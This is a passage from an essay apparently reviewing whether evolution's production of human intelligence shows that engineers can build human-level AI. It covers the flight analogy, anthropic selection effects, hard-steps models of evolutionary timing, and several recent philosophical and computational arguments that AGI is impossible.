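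Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound of this kind. If re-running evolution would work with that much computation, then the most efficient way to produce human-level AI needs at most 10^41 FLOP, and it might need only 10^25. The brain's 20 watts is also an upper bound. We know from it that some device can think like a person on 20 watts, but that doesn't help anyone who doesn't know how to build the device. An upper bound is useful mainly when it is low enough to reach. A result of 10^26 FLOP would have been a good reason to expect human-level AI soon, whereas 10^41 means that re-running evolution is out of reach for now. People who cite the number as proof that AI must be far away are treating an upper bound as a minimum.

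Even as a maximum, the figure holds only if a second run of evolution would also succeed, which requires that the first did not depend on rare luck. The environment must also add little to the total.

### Flight, and problems where engineers are behind

Past cases might support the step from "evolution managed it" to "engineers can", even if calculations of this sort can't. The favourite example is flight. Moravec wrote that birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly well before people managed it. Insects had been flying for over 300 million years. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903, so engineers took about a century. Aircraft now fly faster and higher than any bird and carry loads no bird could lift.

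The engineers also achieved flight without understanding birds very well. A bird's wing flaps, folds, grows from an egg and heals, and much of its intricacy comes from those requirements. An aircraft doesn't have to meet them, so its wing can be simpler. If the same is true of brains, their complexity is weak evidence that intelligence needs a complex design. Evolution would have produced an intricate brain even if a simple network ten times the size could have been just as intelligent.

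The history of flight is much less helpful for predicting dates. Yudkowsky notes that people correctly predicted flight but not that it would come in 1903. Some had expected it decades too early, and others said two years beforehand that it would take another fifty. The Wrights also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. In 1901 they tested some 200 model wings in a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of each directly. Lift is a single force that a balance can measure, and nobody has a comparable instrument for intelligence.

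It is also an example that people picked because it turned out well. A fairer test would list many problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on and see how often the engineers caught up. The research group AI Impacts planned such a test in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), which lists candidates from hovering and jumping to liver function and storing energy. For each one, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to match nature's best design, how efficient their first successful version was, and how closely it resembled the natural one. The page gives no results.

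Results are mixed even across a few of these problems. A commercial solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while most crops store 1 per cent or less of it. But a leaf also builds itself out of air and water and stores the energy as fuel, which no solar panel does. Biology is far ahead in self-repair. A broken bone heals in weeks, and some lizards regrow a lost tail. Engineers have made plastics that release glue into their own cracks, but a car cannot repair its own broken axle. No one has built a living cell from scratch, although cells evolved some four billion years ago. Chalmers could reply that "before long" allows centuries. Still, these cases are evidence against Moravec's inference that anything too hard for our technology should not occur in nature.

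Brains also use much less power than computers for a similar amount of computation. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100 chip. The data centre with 700,000 H100s' worth of chips has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent, around 80 times what a brain uses. The gap is even larger for learning. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, while training Grok 4 on hardware like this, running at full speed throughout, would take about 220 million. This comparison somewhat favours the brain, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is still about half a million times less efficient than the theoretical limit at its temperature, whereas the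 much older enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule, may be close to 100 per cent efficient.

In most of these cases engineers do well when they can aim at one measurable result and supply the fuel, materials and maintenance it requires. They do badly when the machine has to build, feed and mend itself, partly because they have had less need to solve those problems. An animal that can't heal dies, but a car's owner can have it repaired. Human-level AI is closer to flight in this respect, because it is defined only by performance, and a data centre can draw as much power as its owners will pay for. But human-level AI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas no single aircraft hovers like a hummingbird, lands on a twig and crosses the Pacific, and nobody has needed one that does. The Wrights' success is therefore better evidence that engineers can match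 any one human ability than that they can match nearly all of them in one machine.

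## From 2012: whether intelligence evolved by luck

The arguments that engineers can match evolution assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom objected in 2012 that inferring this from the existence of people overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers.

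They compare two possibilities. One is that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. The other is that workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. Either way, everyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so its success here doesn't seem to favour either possibility.

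In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find things by their echoes. People could have existed on a planet without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, they would probably have found none on Earth. Its presence is therefore evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Intelligence on Earth isn't the same kind of evidence, because a planet without it would have nobody to notice that it was missing.

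The objection requires a very large universe. The observable universe contains about 10^24 stars. If nothing existed beyond it and the odds were one in 10^1000, there would almost certainly be no observers anywhere, so the existence of people would count heavily against such odds. But many cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite, in which case observers would arise somewhere however bad the odds.

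### Two ways to reason about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

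The Self-Sampling Assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. Finding that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

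Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see the number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| Probability of heads | Before seeing the room number | After seeing it is 1–10 |
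|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1% | 50% |

The two assumptions therefore lead to different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare, so under self-sampling this finding favours neither possibility. Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10^1000, because a universe where it does contains that many times more observers. Even if all the other evidence favoured the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, the odds that it evolves easily would still be 10^976 to one.

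Shulman illustrates the appeal of self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But the cases may not be alike, because people whose phones don't ring still exist and can notice the silence, while people who are never created can't notice anything. Many philosophers also find it unacceptable that, under self-indication, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it without any astronomical evidence.

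The difficulty with self-sampling is that the answer can depend on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. For example, if you count yourself only among people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads.

Self-indication doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If it usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would have more than four billion years of evolution behind them, and an older one might have colonised the Earth before people evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication still leaves a negligible probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the biological facts, which matter a great deal under self-sampling.

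### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence arose at least once among our ancestors, but not that any arose twice. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food from thieves and deceive each other about where it is. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about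 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

If evolving the intelligence of an octopus from the worm-like ancestor took a trillion years on average, the chance of any lineage except our own doing it in 560 million years would be only about 1 in 1,800. Several did, so the average time was probably far shorter.

Two studies from 2025 compared brain circuits in birds and mammals. Mammals process sights and sounds in the six-layered neocortex, while birds use unlayered clusters of neurons. Signals pass through a similar series of stages in both groups, and anatomists had long argued about whether birds and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. They found that neurons with corresponding places in the circuit form at different times and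 in different regions of the brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved this kind of processing separately.

Henrik Kaessmann's group compared gene activity in individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. The animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but many types of excitatory neuron had diverged. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits using some components inherited from a common ancestor. This makes it unlikely that the layered neocortex is the only workable arrangement, or that all advanced perception depends on a single lucky event, the evolution of the neocortex.

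Convergence can't rule out luck that the lineages shared. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons, and if neurons evolved only once, they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. (Some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would weaken this worry.) The common ancestor could also have had some obscure mechanism that made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Birds and mammals both evolved their largest brains after an asteroid impact ended the age of the dinosaurs, so a single accident may have helped both.

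A crow's intelligence might not scale up, either. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program that beats every human player but can't be adapted to other tasks. If a crow's brain has similar limits, its evolution is weak evidence about how hard human-level intelligence is to reach.

Human-level intelligence is not known to have evolved outside the human family. It may not be improbable, though, since the first species to reach it might prevent others from doing so. Humans have taken over the way of life that relies on complex tools, and they have outlived all other hominins, including the Neanderthals, whose disappearance they may have caused. Convergent evolution is therefore good evidence about the path from a simple nervous system to a crow or an octopus, but the path from there to humans remains uncertain.

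### Carter's coincidence

The dates of evolution offer another way to look for luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun's whole expected life, to within a factor of about two. Evolution depends on genes and environments, and the life of a star depends on nuclear fusion, so nothing obvious connects the two times. He considered three possibilities for how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely:

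- It might take far less time than a planet has. Then people should have appeared much earlier.
- It might take about the same time. Since the average could be anything from millions of years to unimaginably many, this would be a remarkable coincidence.
- It might take far more time than a planet has. Then most planets never produce observers, and the rare successes fall within the habitable period because they have to.

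Carter chose the last and concluded that intelligent life is rare. He thought its evolution required one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", by which he presumably meant something that happened after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

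The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with locks. Someone has to open five locks in a row by trying random combinations, without remembering which ones have failed. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person has one hour to open all five, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.

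In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as they usually would. The three hard locks take similar times, although one is a hundred times harder than another, because you never hear about the attempts that got stuck on a hard lock and ran out of time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts. Similarly, life's appearance soon after the Earth became habitable doesn't show that life begins easily.

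### How many hard steps

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. Its chance of happening within t years is then about λt. If n such steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within t years is about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!. To find how early the successful planets finish, divide this by the chance of finishing within the whole habitable period, T:

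chance of finishing within t, given success within T = (t/T)ⁿ

All the λs cancel, so the finishing date carries information about the number of hard steps but none about how hard they were.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Hanson assumed that the warming Sun would make it uninhabitable in another 1.1 billion years. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or between 21 and 22 per cent. With 100 steps, it would be about one in three billion. So if this model is roughly right, luck can't have sped evolution through hundreds of separate improvements.

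Shulman and Bostrom conclude from the timing that there were fewer than eight hard steps. That bound is too tight, because events with a 21 per cent chance are common. The chance doesn't fall below 5 per cent until there are 14 steps.

The model also limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. If there were seven and the last one produced people, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 per cent. There could easily have been one hard step on the way from ape to human, but probably not several.

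Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with life, but most early designs can never evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first takes over. Few planets would then produce people, but those that did would show no unusual delay. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step. The simple formula will also give too few hard steps if disasters can wipe out the organisms that have passed one, because successful planets will then tend to be those that went quickly from that step to the end. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include such disasters.

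### The 2021 estimate

Carter's model can't show how hard the steps were, but combining it with assumptions about their difficulty gives a range of estimates. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) did this for four transitions: the origins of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language.

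They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition takes on average, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from about five minutes (roughly the time the fastest bacteria take to divide) to 10^19 years. Then they asked how well each combination of averages predicted the actual dates, and corrected for the fact that people could see only a history in which all four transitions happened in time.

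| Chance of all four transitions within Earth's habitable life | Weight before using the dates | Weight after using them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

Using the dates left 89 per cent of the weight on odds worse than one in 10^24, which would mean people are probably alone in the observable universe.

The dates are good evidence against very quick transitions. But we can't use them to tell a transition that takes a hundred billion years on average from one that takes 10^19 years, for the same reason that we can't tell the hard locks apart by their times in Hanson's example. The weight given to the extreme odds therefore depends on the longest average time the researchers allowed at the start. They defend allowing very long averages by pointing out that if a transition needs a particular combination of N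 elements, each with two possible states, there are 2^N combinations to search, or about 10^30 for 100 elements. This may be a fair description of the first living cell, but it is more speculative for language, which other researchers think evolved gradually because each improvement was useful.

The weaker conclusion, that a planet like the Earth has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence, holds under assumptions much less favourable to it. To reach a 50 per cent probability that the chance is at least 1 per cent, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to rule out average times above ten billion years for each transition. But they also assumed that once one transition was complete, the next was equally likely to happen in any year.

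A second, independent example of a transition would change the estimate, as it does for animal intelligence. Bodies made of many cells evolved more than 40 times, so that transition can't be very hard. Earlier fossils would change the estimate much less. Even three-billion-year-old fossils of cells with a nucleus wouldn't rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years. Adopting the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse the result.

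### Waiting for oxygen

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily because he could not think of a reason why people would then have arrived so late, but geologists can suggest several. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps, and that each transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

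Oxygen is their main example. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long-term. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. Animals and cells with a nucleus need much less, but even they could not appear until oxygen had built up, which took about half of that history. On this account, the slow build-up of oxygen explains much of the long early stretch in Brooks's timetable.

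Mills and colleagues also question whether a transition must be improbable if it happened only once. Other cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Plants and algae, for instance, descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years earlier and died out, nobody would know about this second case. The first organisms to make a transition can also prevent others from making it, by using up the available food and space or by changing the environment, as photosynthesis did when it added oxygen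 to the air.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Hanson (2025) replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that they leave important facts unexplained. The major transitions are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, with gaps similar to the billion or so years that the Earth will remain habitable. Hard steps predict this pattern, whereas a series of environmental delays would produce it only by coincidence. Telescopes have also found no sign of other civilisations, which is hard to explain if intelligence is a likely outcome on planets like the Earth.

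The argument from spacing is weaker than it looks, because there are only about five candidates for hard steps and some researchers choose them partly for being well spaced. The lack of visible aliens is a better objection, but it might be because advanced civilisations are short-lived or travel between stars is impractical.

The two explanations can also be combined. Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps hard steps but adds delays after them, during which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. His best estimate is four hard steps without delays, falling to between two and three if the delays total 1.5 billion years. He thinks the most likely candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals. He includes the human step because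 he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried something similar. When they allowed the last two transitions only after oxygen had risen, quick transitions became much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the weight stayed on odds worse than one in 10^12, again partly because their starting assumptions allowed very long average transition times. Environmental delays undermine Carter's reason for ruling out that intelligence evolved easily, but they don't show that it did.

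Astronomers may be able to test these views by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson thinks they will almost certainly find no planet where life has produced an atmosphere like ours. If Mills and colleagues are right, such planets should be common. Finding them would show that the early steps are likely, but not whether brains like ours are likely to evolve.

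### What luck would mean for engineers

If intelligence evolved by luck, we can't safely infer that it is easy to produce from the fact that evolution produced it. Simulating evolution would also take more computation. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to simulate about a million planets, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47.

The human brain would still prove that a solution exists. The history of penicillin shows how much a lucky find can help later researchers. In 1928 a stray spore landed in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes and grew into a mould that killed the bacteria around it. The chemists who later purified the drug already had the mould, so they didn't need another such accident. They still needed years of work, and nobody made penicillin from simple chemicals until 1957.

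It also matters which steps needed luck. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of cells with a nucleus, which engineers can skip, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe and AI still fairly easy to build. Luck in the design of neurons, or in whatever turned an ape's brain into a human one, would be a much bigger problem for building AI. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes it less likely that the steps between those two were very hard.

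Even if the brain evolved by luck, people can examine the result, which natural selection could not do. Shulman points out that nervous systems are easier to study and dissect than some of evolution's earlier inventions. Engineers have already benefited from such study. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found some cells that respond to an edge in one exact place and others that respond to it anywhere in a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial neural network that alternated layers of these two kinds of cell. The networks that made computers good at recognising objects around 2012 had a similar design, although their training method came from mathematics, not from the study of brains.

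A brain is much harder to copy than a mould that grows in a dish. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and one of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Researchers are still working out how the worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour.

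## From 2021: attempted proofs that machines cannot reach human intelligence

Copying a brain is difficult for practical reasons that better instruments may reduce, but some researchers argue for a limit that no instrument or faster computer would remove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made an early attempt to prove such a limit in 1961. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas claimed that people can always see that this statement is true, so the human mind cannot be such a system. Penrose later developed the argument. But people can see that the statement is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and they often don't know this when the rules are complicated.

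Since 2021, three groups of researchers have tried other ways to prove that machines cannot reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same as human-level AI. They argue from the physics of complex systems, the uses of everyday objects and the theory of computation.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published their argument in 2021 and expanded it into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and answer objections. It runs roughly as follows:

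1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of that system.
3. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely a person in natural and social surroundings.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.
5. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

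Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple devices whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. A complex system gains and loses parts, draws energy from outside, changes with its surroundings and can turn tiny differences into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which means what happens to one individual over time can differ from the average over many individuals.

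They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the expected gain is 5 per cent a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value of an initial $100 is about $13,000, but a typical player has about 52 cents left. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

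Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. Training fits a model to past examples. The usual guarantees that the model will do well on new examples assume that these come from the same distribution, meaning the same overall mix of cases. In human life the mix keeps changing, so even excellent results in training don't guarantee good results later.

However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove failure. A doctor who trained in one city has no guarantee of making correct diagnoses in another, but usually makes them, because much is the same in both. Non-ergodicity by itself does not prevent modelling either, since a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems are far less regular than the gamble. That may be true, but then most of the support for the fourth premise must come from properties other than non-ergodicity.

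Some critics cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. Other critics cite the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture, and add that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure.

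Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations and the starting state. Their conclusion is therefore about what people can find out, which is harder to prove than a theorem about computers. William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model of the mind. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded a perfect model. They think nobody can adequately model even a parrot that masters a new situation while looking for food.

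The second premise is the weakest if the goal is to match human performance. Breeders produced the Chihuahua without a mathematical model of a dog, and people who train a neural network specify how it learns without first writing down a model of what it will learn. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a model too, but say it captures only regularities in its data. They predict that machines won't cope with sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material. AlphaEvolve found a new method for multiplying matrices that wasn't in its training material, so the prediction is false as a general rule, unless "cope" means something more demanding.

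### Simon on coping and emulation

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds two arguments in the 2022 book against the view that the brain is a computer. By this view he means that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. He calls the first one the coping argument:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
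2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. Therefore brains are not computers.

An adequate model here means one accurate enough for its purpose. Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but points out that approximations often work well. For example, no general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies under gravity, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, and changed its course.

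He objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the economy and other people, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so travellers pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means only muddling through as people do, the third premise loses its support. This relies heavily on rules of thumb, which a computer can follow without a model of the atmosphere.

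Simon adds that complexity doesn't explain success. A hurricane is complex and chaotic, but it doesn't last long. An organism has to control what happens inside it, and he thinks computation is the best available account of how a brain does that.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the coping argument is not theirs, and they agree that it is flawed as Simon states it. They also object to his suggestion that people cope only within a particular niche, arguing that human intelligence can deal with any subject in any place. But people can think about a subject without mastering it, as Simon's examples of weather and markets suggest.

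The emulation argument concerns copying the brain itself:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. Human brains are among those systems.
3. If computers cannot adequately model brains, nobody can emulate a brain on a computer closely enough.
4. If nobody can emulate a brain closely enough, brains are not computers.
5. Therefore brains are not computers.

Simon replies that emulating a particular brain differs from producing a brain of the same general kind. Forecasters cannot predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, even if nobody could write a program that makes every choice Simon would make, someone might still be able to write one that thinks as well as he does.

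The same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks. Without a network's exact settings, nobody can build a perfect copy of it, because one slightly stronger connection may change a decision and everything that follows. But the network runs on a computer, so the lack of a perfect copy does not show that something isn't a computer.

Simon uses the SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s, to show that a rougher imitation can be enough. It could not reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer, but musicians made real music with it. A sceptic would have to show that whatever a machine leaves out is what makes human thought intelligent.

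Exact likeness matters more for some uses than for others. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues discuss using simulated people in place of real ones in psychological research. They compare such a simulation to a program that draws the hands of a pocket watch. The program shows the right time, but a researcher could not use it to find out what happens when someone tightens the spring. They conclude that simulated people will remain poor substitutes for the foreseeable future, though better ones may be theoretically possible. Since the watch program still tells the time, the objection applies much more to reproducing the mechanism of human thought than to reproducing its performance.

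### Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on new uses for things

A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base an argument against AGI on such cases. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for something that an organism's surroundings offer it, whether helpful or harmful. A step affords climbing, for example. Their argument is roughly this:

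1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. What an object is useful for depends on the goals, abilities and situation of its user, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with objects, properties and relations that its designers defined, explicitly or implicitly, and with whatever follows from them.
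4. Therefore no algorithm can find truly new affordances, and AGI is impossible within the present approach to AI.

For the second premise, they consider an engine block. People can use one as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone can know that it makes a good paperweight without knowing that its corners are good for cracking coconuts. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) had argued that set theory cannot describe affordances, and that therefore no theory based on sets can predict how life will evolve.

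The third premise fits traditional planning programs well. Such a program can deduce that an engine block will open a coconut only if someone has told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

Programs that learn are different, because their designers don't have to list uses. The designers of a network that produces text choose the symbols it can produce, as a piano maker chooses the 88 notes without listing the tunes. The network can describe any use that English can describe, including uses its designers never thought of. Experiments can test whether it picks out the useful ones from the vast number of useless ones.

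Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the algorithm and the training data still implicitly fix what a learning system can find, and that its designers choose how to score the system. But if "implicitly" covers everything the system could ever express, people have such limits too, since human senses and muscles allow only certain signals. If it covers only what the designers had in mind, the premise is false for systems that learn.

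Roli and colleagues also argue that giving a program a body would not help. Suppose a robot must open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might detect that the block is hard and sharp, but it could not determine that these properties matter and the block's position doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, none of the early ones will look like progress. This is a real problem, but Lehman and Stanley's novelty search usually got simulated robots through a deceptive maze, although nobody had specified which steps would be useful. The experimenters did choose what would count as novel, and Roli and colleagues could fairly cite that choice in reply.

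They trace these limits to the fact that algorithms have no goals of their own. Like the enactivists, they hold that only a system that maintains itself can have such goals. They also say that the inputs to an AI system wholly determine its outputs, so none of its actions arise from its own history. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's connection strengths are such a history, since they result from its training. This refutes the claim about history but leaves open whether an algorithm can have goals of its own.

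Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to Dreyfus's question of how anyone knows what is relevant. They describe organisms as living in a "large world", where problems are vague and information is scarce or misleading, while algorithms exist in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. What matters about water, for example, depends on the organism as well as on the water. A paramecium has to drill through something like syrup at its scale, while a porpoise has to deal with currents and drag.

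Jaeger and colleagues hold that an organism's goals, actions and affordances continually shape one another, and that no algorithm can completely capture such a circular process. But computers routinely simulate predator and prey populations whose sizes depend on each other, so circularity alone is not an obstacle. Roli and colleagues themselves mention a program that models a circular diagram of living organisation by the biologist Robert Rosen. They also accept that researchers can always extend a formal model to include a newly discovered behaviour, though this work would never be finished. People never finish discovering uses for things either, so a machine with an incomplete model could still match them.

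Jaeger has kept to his position. In a 2026 Brain Inspired interview, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he discusses judging which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

A more serious objection, which Roli and colleagues raise themselves, is that no experiment may be able to distinguish a true agent from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates one. They write that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. Biologists may find that a good reason to accept the account, but this answer doesn't identify any task at which the imitation would fail. Roli and colleagues also accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and that engineers might get past the limit by building computers or robots out of living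 cells.

### The theorem about learning from human behaviour

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to reproduce human intelligence with perfect data about human behaviour and any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. They conclude that her task is still infeasible, although it is possible in principle.

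The data are pairs of a situation and what a person did in it. From these, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than random guessing would:

chance that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n symbols to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours appropriate in s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The learning method need not always find such a program, but its chance of finding one must also shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

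The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the problem pairs a string of zeros and ones with an answer, also 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of these is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. The theorem assumes, as computer scientists generally believe, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, even using random choices.

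The proof then connects the two problems:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works for any source of examples.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its answer as the behaviour.
3. Run the learning method, and test the resulting program on new examples.
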